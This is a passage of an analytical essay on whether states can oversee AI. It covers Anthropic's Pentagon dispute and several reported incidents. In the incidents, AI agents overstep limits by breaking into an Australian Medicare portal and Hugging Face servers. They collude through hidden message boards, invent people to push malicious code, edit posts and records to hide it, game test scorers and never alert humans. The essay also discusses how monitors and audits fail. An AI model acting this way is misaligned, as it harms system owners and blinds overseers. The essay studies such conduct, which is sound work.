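On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who backed the request a week later. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026).

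Two days after that, the court had still not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

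A court win would probably come too late to restore Claude's former position at the Pentagon. By November the Pentagon had had more than eight months to install other companies' models, and no judge had suggested that it would have to remove them.

### If the developer had resisted

Anthropic's resistance was mild compared with that of the Janissaries or Wagner. In February it turned down a contract term, offered to help its replacement and sued. In June it complied with the order the same evening.

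The obedience condition explains the difference fairly well. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it risked a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company that investors would later value at more than $900 billion. Anthropic estimated that Hegseth's boycott could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, but it was able to go to court, and Lin blocked the boycott within a month. If it had ignored an export-control order, it would have been openly breaking the law while its executives and offices were within reach of the police. It had also filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public. But these were two decisions by one company that has long campaigned on AI safety, and another developer might have given in sooner or held out longer.

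If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running, officials could have gone to the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, and then to whoever ran the remaining data centres. This would probably have taken days instead of hours, and the model would still have been shut down. Secret disobedience would be harder to deal with. Willison's script could show that the public had lost access to Fable 5, but not whether a foreign engineer at Anthropic was still using it internally, which the directive also forbade.

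A developer could also resist by withdrawing its service. Anthropic's ability to do this differed between the two disputes. It removed Fable 5 from customers worldwide in under five hours, because they reached the model through servers that Anthropic or its partners could close to them. According to the California court's findings, it could not have removed Claude from the Pentagon's networks, because the military was running copies that Anthropic could not reach. If the company had walked out in the middle of the Iran campaign, the Pentagon would have kept the Claude it had, whereas Ukrainian troops near Beryslav lost Starlink the same day. The Pentagon would still have lost the next version and the engineers' help, a loss that would matter more each month.

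Where a model runs may therefore matter more than what the contract allows. If a ministry uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic or the US government can cut off its access within hours, whereas a ministry running its own copy can keep using the model during a dispute.

### If the state had no substitute

Hegseth could truthfully tell Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Even with two willing suppliers, the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and had not finished after nearly seven.

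Without those suppliers, the same calculation gives a very different result. If the Pentagon had needed two years to build a replacement, it would have lost a full year of Claude's work by removing Claude on the first day. That would have made the threat of a ban less believable and a refusal more attractive. The government could still have turned to the Defense Production Act or kept running its existing copies as they slowly became outdated.

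None of that helps if the fault is in the model. Michael warned in the memo of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude, but the Pentagon kept using Claude in a bombing campaign. Lin took this kind of inconsistency as a sign that officials did not believe their own warning, and the email of 4 March makes that the more likely explanation. If they did believe it, the world's strongest military kept using a system it thought might be sabotaged, because it was at war and had no replacement ready.

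## Whether a state can see what AI systems do without their makers

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic concerned sabotage that nobody had observed. In the same months, AI agents did enter computer systems without permission, including one that belonged to a government. Officials can't stop or punish a breach they don't know about, and they learned of most of these breaches from the developer or from private researchers.

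### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

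When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the portal held only aggregate statistics.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
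|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
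| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.)

OpenAI accounts for nearly all of the delay before the portal closed. It took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to email anyone in Australia, using a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have given notice much sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

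Once Services Australia had the tip, it could check much of the story itself. Its testers confirmed the weakness, and its staff went through the server's logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. But the logs didn't show why the agent had attacked or where else it had been, so the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, had to ask OpenAI.

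The government also depended on OpenAI for the timing of the news. On 18 September a minister's aide worried that the company might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to make anything public without mutual consent.

### What Australia did about it

A briefing for the minister that day described the breach as low-impact, with no regulatory implications. Within a week the facts had barely changed, but the public knew them, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was saying that the breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

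Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce. Part of its job is to examine why government systems failed to notice the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Signals Directorate joined a forensic investigation, and the minister asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected one (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

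At the time of the October hearing, OpenAI had apologised and officials were still considering whether it had broken the law. Prosecution could be difficult because laws against computer intrusion usually depend on a person's intent, and no employee seems to have told the agent to break in.

### American government websites and a German wiki

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. They took public information from the Census Bureau and from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* adds that one agent used login details found online to reach the Census data, and that others posted SEC data on a forum. OpenAI said none of this was a breach.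 This happened in the summer, but the company told the agencies only "in recent weeks".

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found a more serious attempt by searching the open web. An agent that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. The department checked its systems and reported no effect on its website or databases. That is consistent with a failed attack but doesn't show whether staff noticed the attempt. Transluce also found unauthorised activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites in five states, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

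Private researchers had been finding such traces for weeks. A group called the Nightingale collective discovered that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months (Fortune, 2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks without telling the public. Six independent investigations then found more than ten other websites that agents had used to communicate (The Express Tribune, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*), though much of this activity was closer to spam than to hacking.

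Any government could hire people to do the same searches. But the volunteers succeeded because the agents wrote on pages that anyone could read, and an agent that stays on private servers leaves nothing for them to find. A website's owner can see that something has misused the site, but usually only the developer's records show which model did it and what its instructions were.

### The Gemini test

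The evidence is thinner for a case involving Google's Gemini. In May 2026, the model got into the systems of three real companies on its own during a cybersecurity test, according to a single paragraph in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language article about the Medicare breach. The case became public in September.

That paragraph doesn't identify the three companies or whoever discovered the intrusion, so it doesn't show whether any government knew before the public did. It does suggest that long delays are not unique to OpenAI.

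### When a developer would rather stay silent

OpenAI did eventually tell Australia, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. One could conclude that a state can manage without its own means of detection as long as developers are honest. Some invented numbers show when that is true. Suppose a maker finds and reports a share *m* of its agents' breaches, and the state independently finds a share *d*. The state then learns of

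1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

of them.

| | Maker reports 80% of breaches | Maker reports none |
|---|---|---|
| State finds 5% itself | 81% | 5% |
| State finds 40% itself | 88% | 40% |

If the maker reports the breaches it finds, an eightfold increase in the state's own detection raises the chance that the state learns of a breach by only seven percentage points, so a finance ministry would probably consider the extra spending wasteful. But the state depends entirely on its own detection if the maker stays silent. The formula slightly overstates how much the maker and the state would detect together, since the state would probably overlook the same breaches as the maker.

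Developers are also more likely to report breaches if the state can detect them itself. Suppose a law requires developers to report breaches, reporting does a company 10 units of harm through lost contracts and embarrassment, and the fine for concealment is 50 units. If the chance that someone else will find the breach is 5%, the expected fine is 2.5 units and the company does better by hiding it. If the chance is 40%, the expected fine is 20 units and the company does better by reporting. A reporting law like the one Australia is considering therefore works partly through the threat of independent discovery. Much of that threat currently comes from volunteers.

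### What Britain found for itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has caught agents misbehaving without waiting for a developer to tell it. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into a range and retrieve protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents live internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities.

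AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, it tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

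OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. Another company's agent had left an access token in public for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Sol used it. Sol also connected a server holding attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work (OpenAI, 2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
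| Five other models | 44 | None |

These rates are less reliable than they look. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, AISI had also written the task incorrectly, and the agent believed no permitted solution existed. Other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

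AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so detection took about three days, and AISI told the public a week later. In Australia, detection took 83 days and depended on an email. But AISI had a much easier job because it was watching its own machines and had full transcripts of what the agents did.

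AISI, a British government body, was also running the agents, which spent three days trying to deceive strangers. It found out through general security monitoring because it had built no monitoring for the test itself. AISI has since promised monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and tighter limits on internet access.

A private tester, Irregular, had a similar accident that month. It had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The made-up name of a practice target was also a real web address, and a model broke into the site at that address.

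### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September AISI published results from a safer kind of test that simulated the outside world too. The test measured how often a model would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people install. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often than the company's earlier models.

A simulation harms nobody, but a model may realise that it is in one. In April AISI reported that an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) had worked out which organisation was testing it, who one of the human operators was, and a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model with that knowledge might behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse, because it thinks the victims are fictional. AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 had believed that its July attack was part of an exercise.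 So the simulations show that Astra will attack without instructions under some conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in a ministry's network.

Good results would be no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI published that report on 3 September, 25 days before AISI's result appeared. AISI had tested Astra before release, but it has no legal power to hold a model back, so it could influence the release only by persuading OpenAI.

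### What evaluators need from developers

AISI is a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or inspects its safety work. Many proposals for controlling AI rely on such bodies to give governments an independent view, but AISI's tests show how much that view depends on the developer.

AISI could run Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their classifiers only because it is what it calls a "trusted testing partner". The models aren't on sale in that form. For earlier tests of safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI in-depth access to its systems and did custom engineering work to make this possible. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration, so a developer that disliked its findings could offer less access next time. AISI would then have to rely mainly on the public version of the model.

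That would hurt the developer's reputation, since customers and journalists would ask what it was hiding. This risk is a reasonable safeguard while a good reputation for safety helps to sell models, but it is a weaker one against a company that expects to sell them anyway.

Investigating an incident can require even more cooperation. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two people from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying how the agents had behaved. OpenAI could redact the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. That is reassuring about what the investigators saw, but a state would still have to take OpenAI's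 word that they had seen everything.

Tests of this kind can also examine the wrong systems. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, so even a perfect evaluation of the company's public models would not have revealed what the agent was doing. Detecting such activity requires monitoring the agents that developers run for their own purposes.

A state can test open-weight models without asking anyone. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government with no access to any developer could therefore learn roughly what the best models could do half a year ago. It would learn much less about how those models tend to behave, since models given the same task in AISI's July test behaved very differently.

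### Powers to inspect

A legal right to inspect would at least mean that a state's access didn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The European Commission has had the strongest such right since August 2026, when it gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

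Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked in September whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. If OpenAI did answer only the EU, the Commission's powers had some effect within weeks. But none of the breaches in Australia, the United States or on the German wiki was discovered through those powers. The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover an agent used only in a developer's internal tests. Most of the servers, logs and engineers are in the United States, and a company willing to give up its European customers could refuse to cooperate.

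Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028.

The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes internal controls and external audits. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as a way for the industry to police itself. A company that broke its promise by turning its auditor away would not be breaking the law. The auditors might still find a good deal, because a company may show more to auditors it has invited in than to a prosecutor. How much of what they find reaches the government depends on the company.

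### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials who report to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Another member is Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

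Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, at least identified the right problem when he said on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us" that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk. Australia had been in that position a month earlier. Kupor suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and punish failures. He was still discussing this as a possibility two weeks after the accord, which suggests that nobody had settled how the audits would work.

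Clayton has compared future oversight with the risk models that banks developed in cooperation with financial regulators. The comparison is useful, but bank supervisors can demand to see a bank's books. For the Force to do the same job, Congress would probably have to give someone a similar right to see developers' logs. Clayton has said the Force will review current law and consider what Congress might do. He has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", so he may be reluctant to recommend anything that slows American companies.

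The Justice Department can already investigate crimes, and on 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate its cases involving AI. A memorandum gives the task force six jobs, including organising criminal and civil enforcement, preventing conflicts between the work of separate offices, and acting as the main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the stated targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A model that breaks into a website without anyone's instructions does not fit that list well. Prosecutors with a warrant could seize a developer's records, which AISI and METR cannot do, but they need grounds for the warrant. Without its own means of detection, the department would mostly get those grounds from a developer's confession, a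 whistleblower or a volunteer.

### Reading the evidence with AI

Even if a state obtained a developer's logs, people alone could not review data on the scale that OpenAI handles. In October, OpenAI was using 7,000 specialised chips to review about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaviour, and its own AI models did part of the work. The review cost more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate. If all the data were plain text and a very fast reader got through a megabyte a day, a million readers would need about 137 years. Much of the data may not be text, but no realistic correction would change the conclusion.

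An agency with the same logs would therefore need AI to search them. If it used OpenAI's models, they would be checking for misconduct by themselves or closely related models, and a shared fault or a secret loyalty could make the search unreliable. AISI also partly relies on such tools. In July, a few weeks before its incident, its engineers reported using frontier models to look for security mistakes in their own research platform. After the incident, staff combined automated scanning of the transcripts with analysis by human experts. This is a sensible precaution for 122 runs but would be much harder for billions.

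The agency could use a rival company's model instead, but that model's guardrails might hinder the investigation. This happened to Hugging Face when it used American frontier models to analyse the attack on its systems, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face ended up using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An American or European security agency might not want to rely on a Chinese model, though it could run the model on its own computers with no outside connection.

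The agency could test whichever model it chose before using it. Staff could hide 100 staged breaches in a set of logs and count how many the model found. If it found 90, they would have some idea of how much it missed, and they could compare several models on the same set. The result would hold only for the kinds of breach staff had thought to stage, and a model that recognised the staged breaches might report them but not real ones.

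## Whether AI enforcers would act against other AI systems

An agency that uses one AI model to search another model's logs relies on it to report misconduct by a similar system. Police forces and armies may later want AI systems to disable or fight other AI systems. Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence that this will become unavoidable. If she is right, a state's control over AI will depend on whether its AI enforcers act against similar systems.

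### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, proposed an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that band together against any system that tries to exploit or dominate the rest. He takes the name from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose Leviathan, as Hendrycks describes it, holds a monopoly on legitimate violence, much like Weber's state.

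Hendrycks thinks AI systems with different goals could restrain a power-seeking system, with humans helping them and belonging to the group. The idea comes from anthropology. In a troop of capuchin monkeys, the strongest male takes the best of everything. Humans can prevent this because weaker people gang up on a bully and because weapons let a small person defeat a large one. Hendrycks argues that laws matter little without someone to enforce them, and that developers should start early on building the means for AI systems to cooperate. The internet's designers left security until later, and engineers have been patching it for decades.

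A group of AI systems can restrain any one member only if the others combined are stronger than it. Suppose the most capable system has a strength of 40 and five others have 12 each. Together the five have 60 and can stop it. If one stands aside, the other four have 48 and can still stop it, but if two stand aside, the remaining three have only 36 and lose. Davidson's account of coups suggests that most forces stand aside. If the leading system's strength grows to 61, the others cannot stop it even if all five act.

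Hendrycks also warns that helping AI systems to cooperate would be "catastrophic if they decided to collude against humans". He wants to keep the systems dependent on people, and compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material the algae make. But he admits that people have little to offer advanced AI, and that competition would favour systems that manage without people. For the obedience condition, this means that humans would have trouble making loyalty worth much to AI systems.

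He still finds it plausible that a group of systems with different goals would be less dangerous than one powerful system. This depends on their goals really differing. The group could also fail if its members share a fault or act together for some other reason, and a government might not know beforehand whether the systems would obey. An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides evidence on all these problems.

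### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a "flag". The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved.

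On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help, and others replied. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI would score their work, and they saw Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source. On 10 July one agent found login details that people had left exposed online. By the next afternoon hundreds of agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

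| What METR found | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Agents already on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533, of which over 90% joined |
| Cases in which an agent considered alerting humans | 3 to 6, in about 1,300 transcripts |
| Agents that tried to alert humans | None |

The other 500 agents should not be counted as refusers. Of the 533 on the board beforehand, at most 53 stayed out. Most of the rest had probably finished before the attack or arrived as it was ending.

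No AI system stopped the attack. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed they had lost access and decided to wait. Others turned to OpenAI's own network and had gained control of a research cluster by the time a security alert exposed them on 19 July.

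Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The rate of such incidents is unknown because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

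### The mistake the agents shared

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They didn't submit them because they had read the test's published paper and believed a scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. The attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

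This is a real example of the danger of shared faults. Hundreds of agents pooled their work for days and still acted on the same false belief. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they had little reason to read the paper differently. The belief was sensible given what the paper described, though, and a group of people might have made the same mistake.

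The agents did correct one another when they got new facts. One agent predicted, on little evidence, when their virtual machines would next restart, and others soon showed that it was wrong. But the agents got no such feedback about the scorer until one of them submitted its work, and by then that agent could no longer easily tell the others what had happened.

Similar models can also coordinate without saying much. Two agents separately invented the same kind of mailbox about five hours apart. Agents also often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to follow without more context. METR thinks this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This ability could help AI police work together, but it could also help AI systems plan a revolt.

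Using different companies' models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

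This evidence comes from exam questions and a test of screening job applicants, and the models are now old. Two models that get the same chemistry question wrong might still differ in how well they detect a break-in. But if the pattern carries over, a second monitor adds much less protection than it appears to. If two monitors each miss 10% of breaches and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If the second misses 60% of the breaches the first missed, together they miss 6%.

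### Why the agents joined in

METR used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and did not check the results in detail. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Because another agent had assigned them work | 25 |
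| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents therefore thought the attack would help with their own tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk that AI systems will side with each other against people, because an enforcer with no impossible task of its own would have had less reason to join the attack.

However, some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent agreed. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. But their behavior suggests that an enforcer could not rely on the threat of shutdown to deter an agent that expects others to continue its work.

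OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training its models to work in teams. If so, better training may reduce it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training to make models distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. An army would still want its agents to cooperate closely, so they would need to tell a fellow agent's legitimate request from an improper one, even under pressure.

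The agents in July were bad at opposing other agents. One was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

### The agents that refused

A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes two that refused because the attack was unethical or plainly hacking, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither organisation says how many agents resisted. These cases show that a model can resist others like it, but they were too rare to stop an attack by 700 agents.

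Agents also objected to particular tactics. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the group for permission. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed.

The veto was part of a system of rules the agents had invented. Agents could also tell others to "hold", and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. This was a small example of a group of AI systems restraining its own members, as Hendrycks had proposed, but most of the rules served the attack. Enforcement was also inconsistent. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and proceeded when nobody answered.

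The lack of reports to humans looks worse than the number of refusals, but the set-up partly explains it. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it, though they didn't look for one. OpenAI had not appointed any of them to police the rest. An agent with orders to watch the others and a button for calling a human might have behaved differently. In the earlier experiment with a criminal chief executive, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn people without being told to.

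### AI systems as judges of other AI systems

METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This meant that a model that had taken part in the attack was investigating it.

Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it wrongly treated the other agents' approval as an excuse and suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

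METR found no case in which Sol lied, but could not rule out that it had. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts might make Sol more likely to collude with the agents. Any AI enforcer that has to read what suspects write will face this problem, because suspects can address the enforcer directly.

Other research suggests that leniency towards similar models is common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The judges were marking answers to questions, so the result is better evidence of biased grading than of any wish to protect another model.

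METR's access to the evidence was limited too. Its investigators could not question the research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. A comment on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticises OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

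### Monitors that would have raised the alarm

AI systems may still be useful as guards despite Sol's leniency. OpenAI has an AI reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

OpenAI also uses models to monitor other models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make the monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well its monitoring would have worked at the time, or would work against a different kind of attack. Even so, it is good evidence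 that a model can recognise misconduct by models from the same company when that is its only job.

An AI guard that raises an alarm has little chance of controlling other agents if humans leave them running. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

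OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would remove the delay, but it would also let a faulty or manipulated monitor shut down systems that were working properly. If those systems ran a hospital or an air defence network, the shutdown could do as much harm as the misconduct the monitor was meant to stop.

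These monitors depend on models writing down what they are actually thinking. The agents in July openly discussed their plans to cheat, and METR saw no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though many wanted to alter the record of their actions. METR found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. The next models may be less open, since OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model, is harder to monitor.

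### Auditing a model's aims

A government could also examine an enforcer before trusting it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to please the automated raters used in its training even when this made its answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the raters liked chocolate. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its aim discovered it.

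The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. A government that rents an AI system from a supplier can normally only talk to it too, and one that runs an open model has the weights but often lacks the training data. A state that wants to audit its AI enforcers should therefore insist on access to both the weights and the training data before it signs a contract.

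The experiment was easier than a search for a secret loyalty would be. The model's odd habits appeared in everyday answers, whereas a model loyal to a plotter might behave perfectly until the coup. The teams also knew there was something to find. Inspectors of a real model wouldn't know that, so if they found nothing, they would have to decide when to stop looking.

### Models that recognise tests

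A staged crime is a poor test of an AI enforcer if the enforcer can tell that it is staged. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92.

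The researchers had asked the question, so the result doesn't show that a model would wonder about it unprompted or change its behaviour. The Hugging Face agents did both. They knew they were in a test and spent days thinking about how OpenAI would score it, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". The agents guessed wrong about the scoring, so an agent's attempt to please its examiners can cause harm even when it misunderstands what they want.

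The agents aimed this behaviour mostly at the automated scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to avoid being caught by humans. A system that deliberately hides from people would be much harder to test, and the July attack provides little evidence that one exists.

### From tests to offices and armies

Suppose an AI enforcer fails to act against other AI systems in a share *f* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

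(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

An AI enforcer that fails to act against other AI systems in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So 300 tests without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real cases and that the enforcer cannot tell the tests from real cases.

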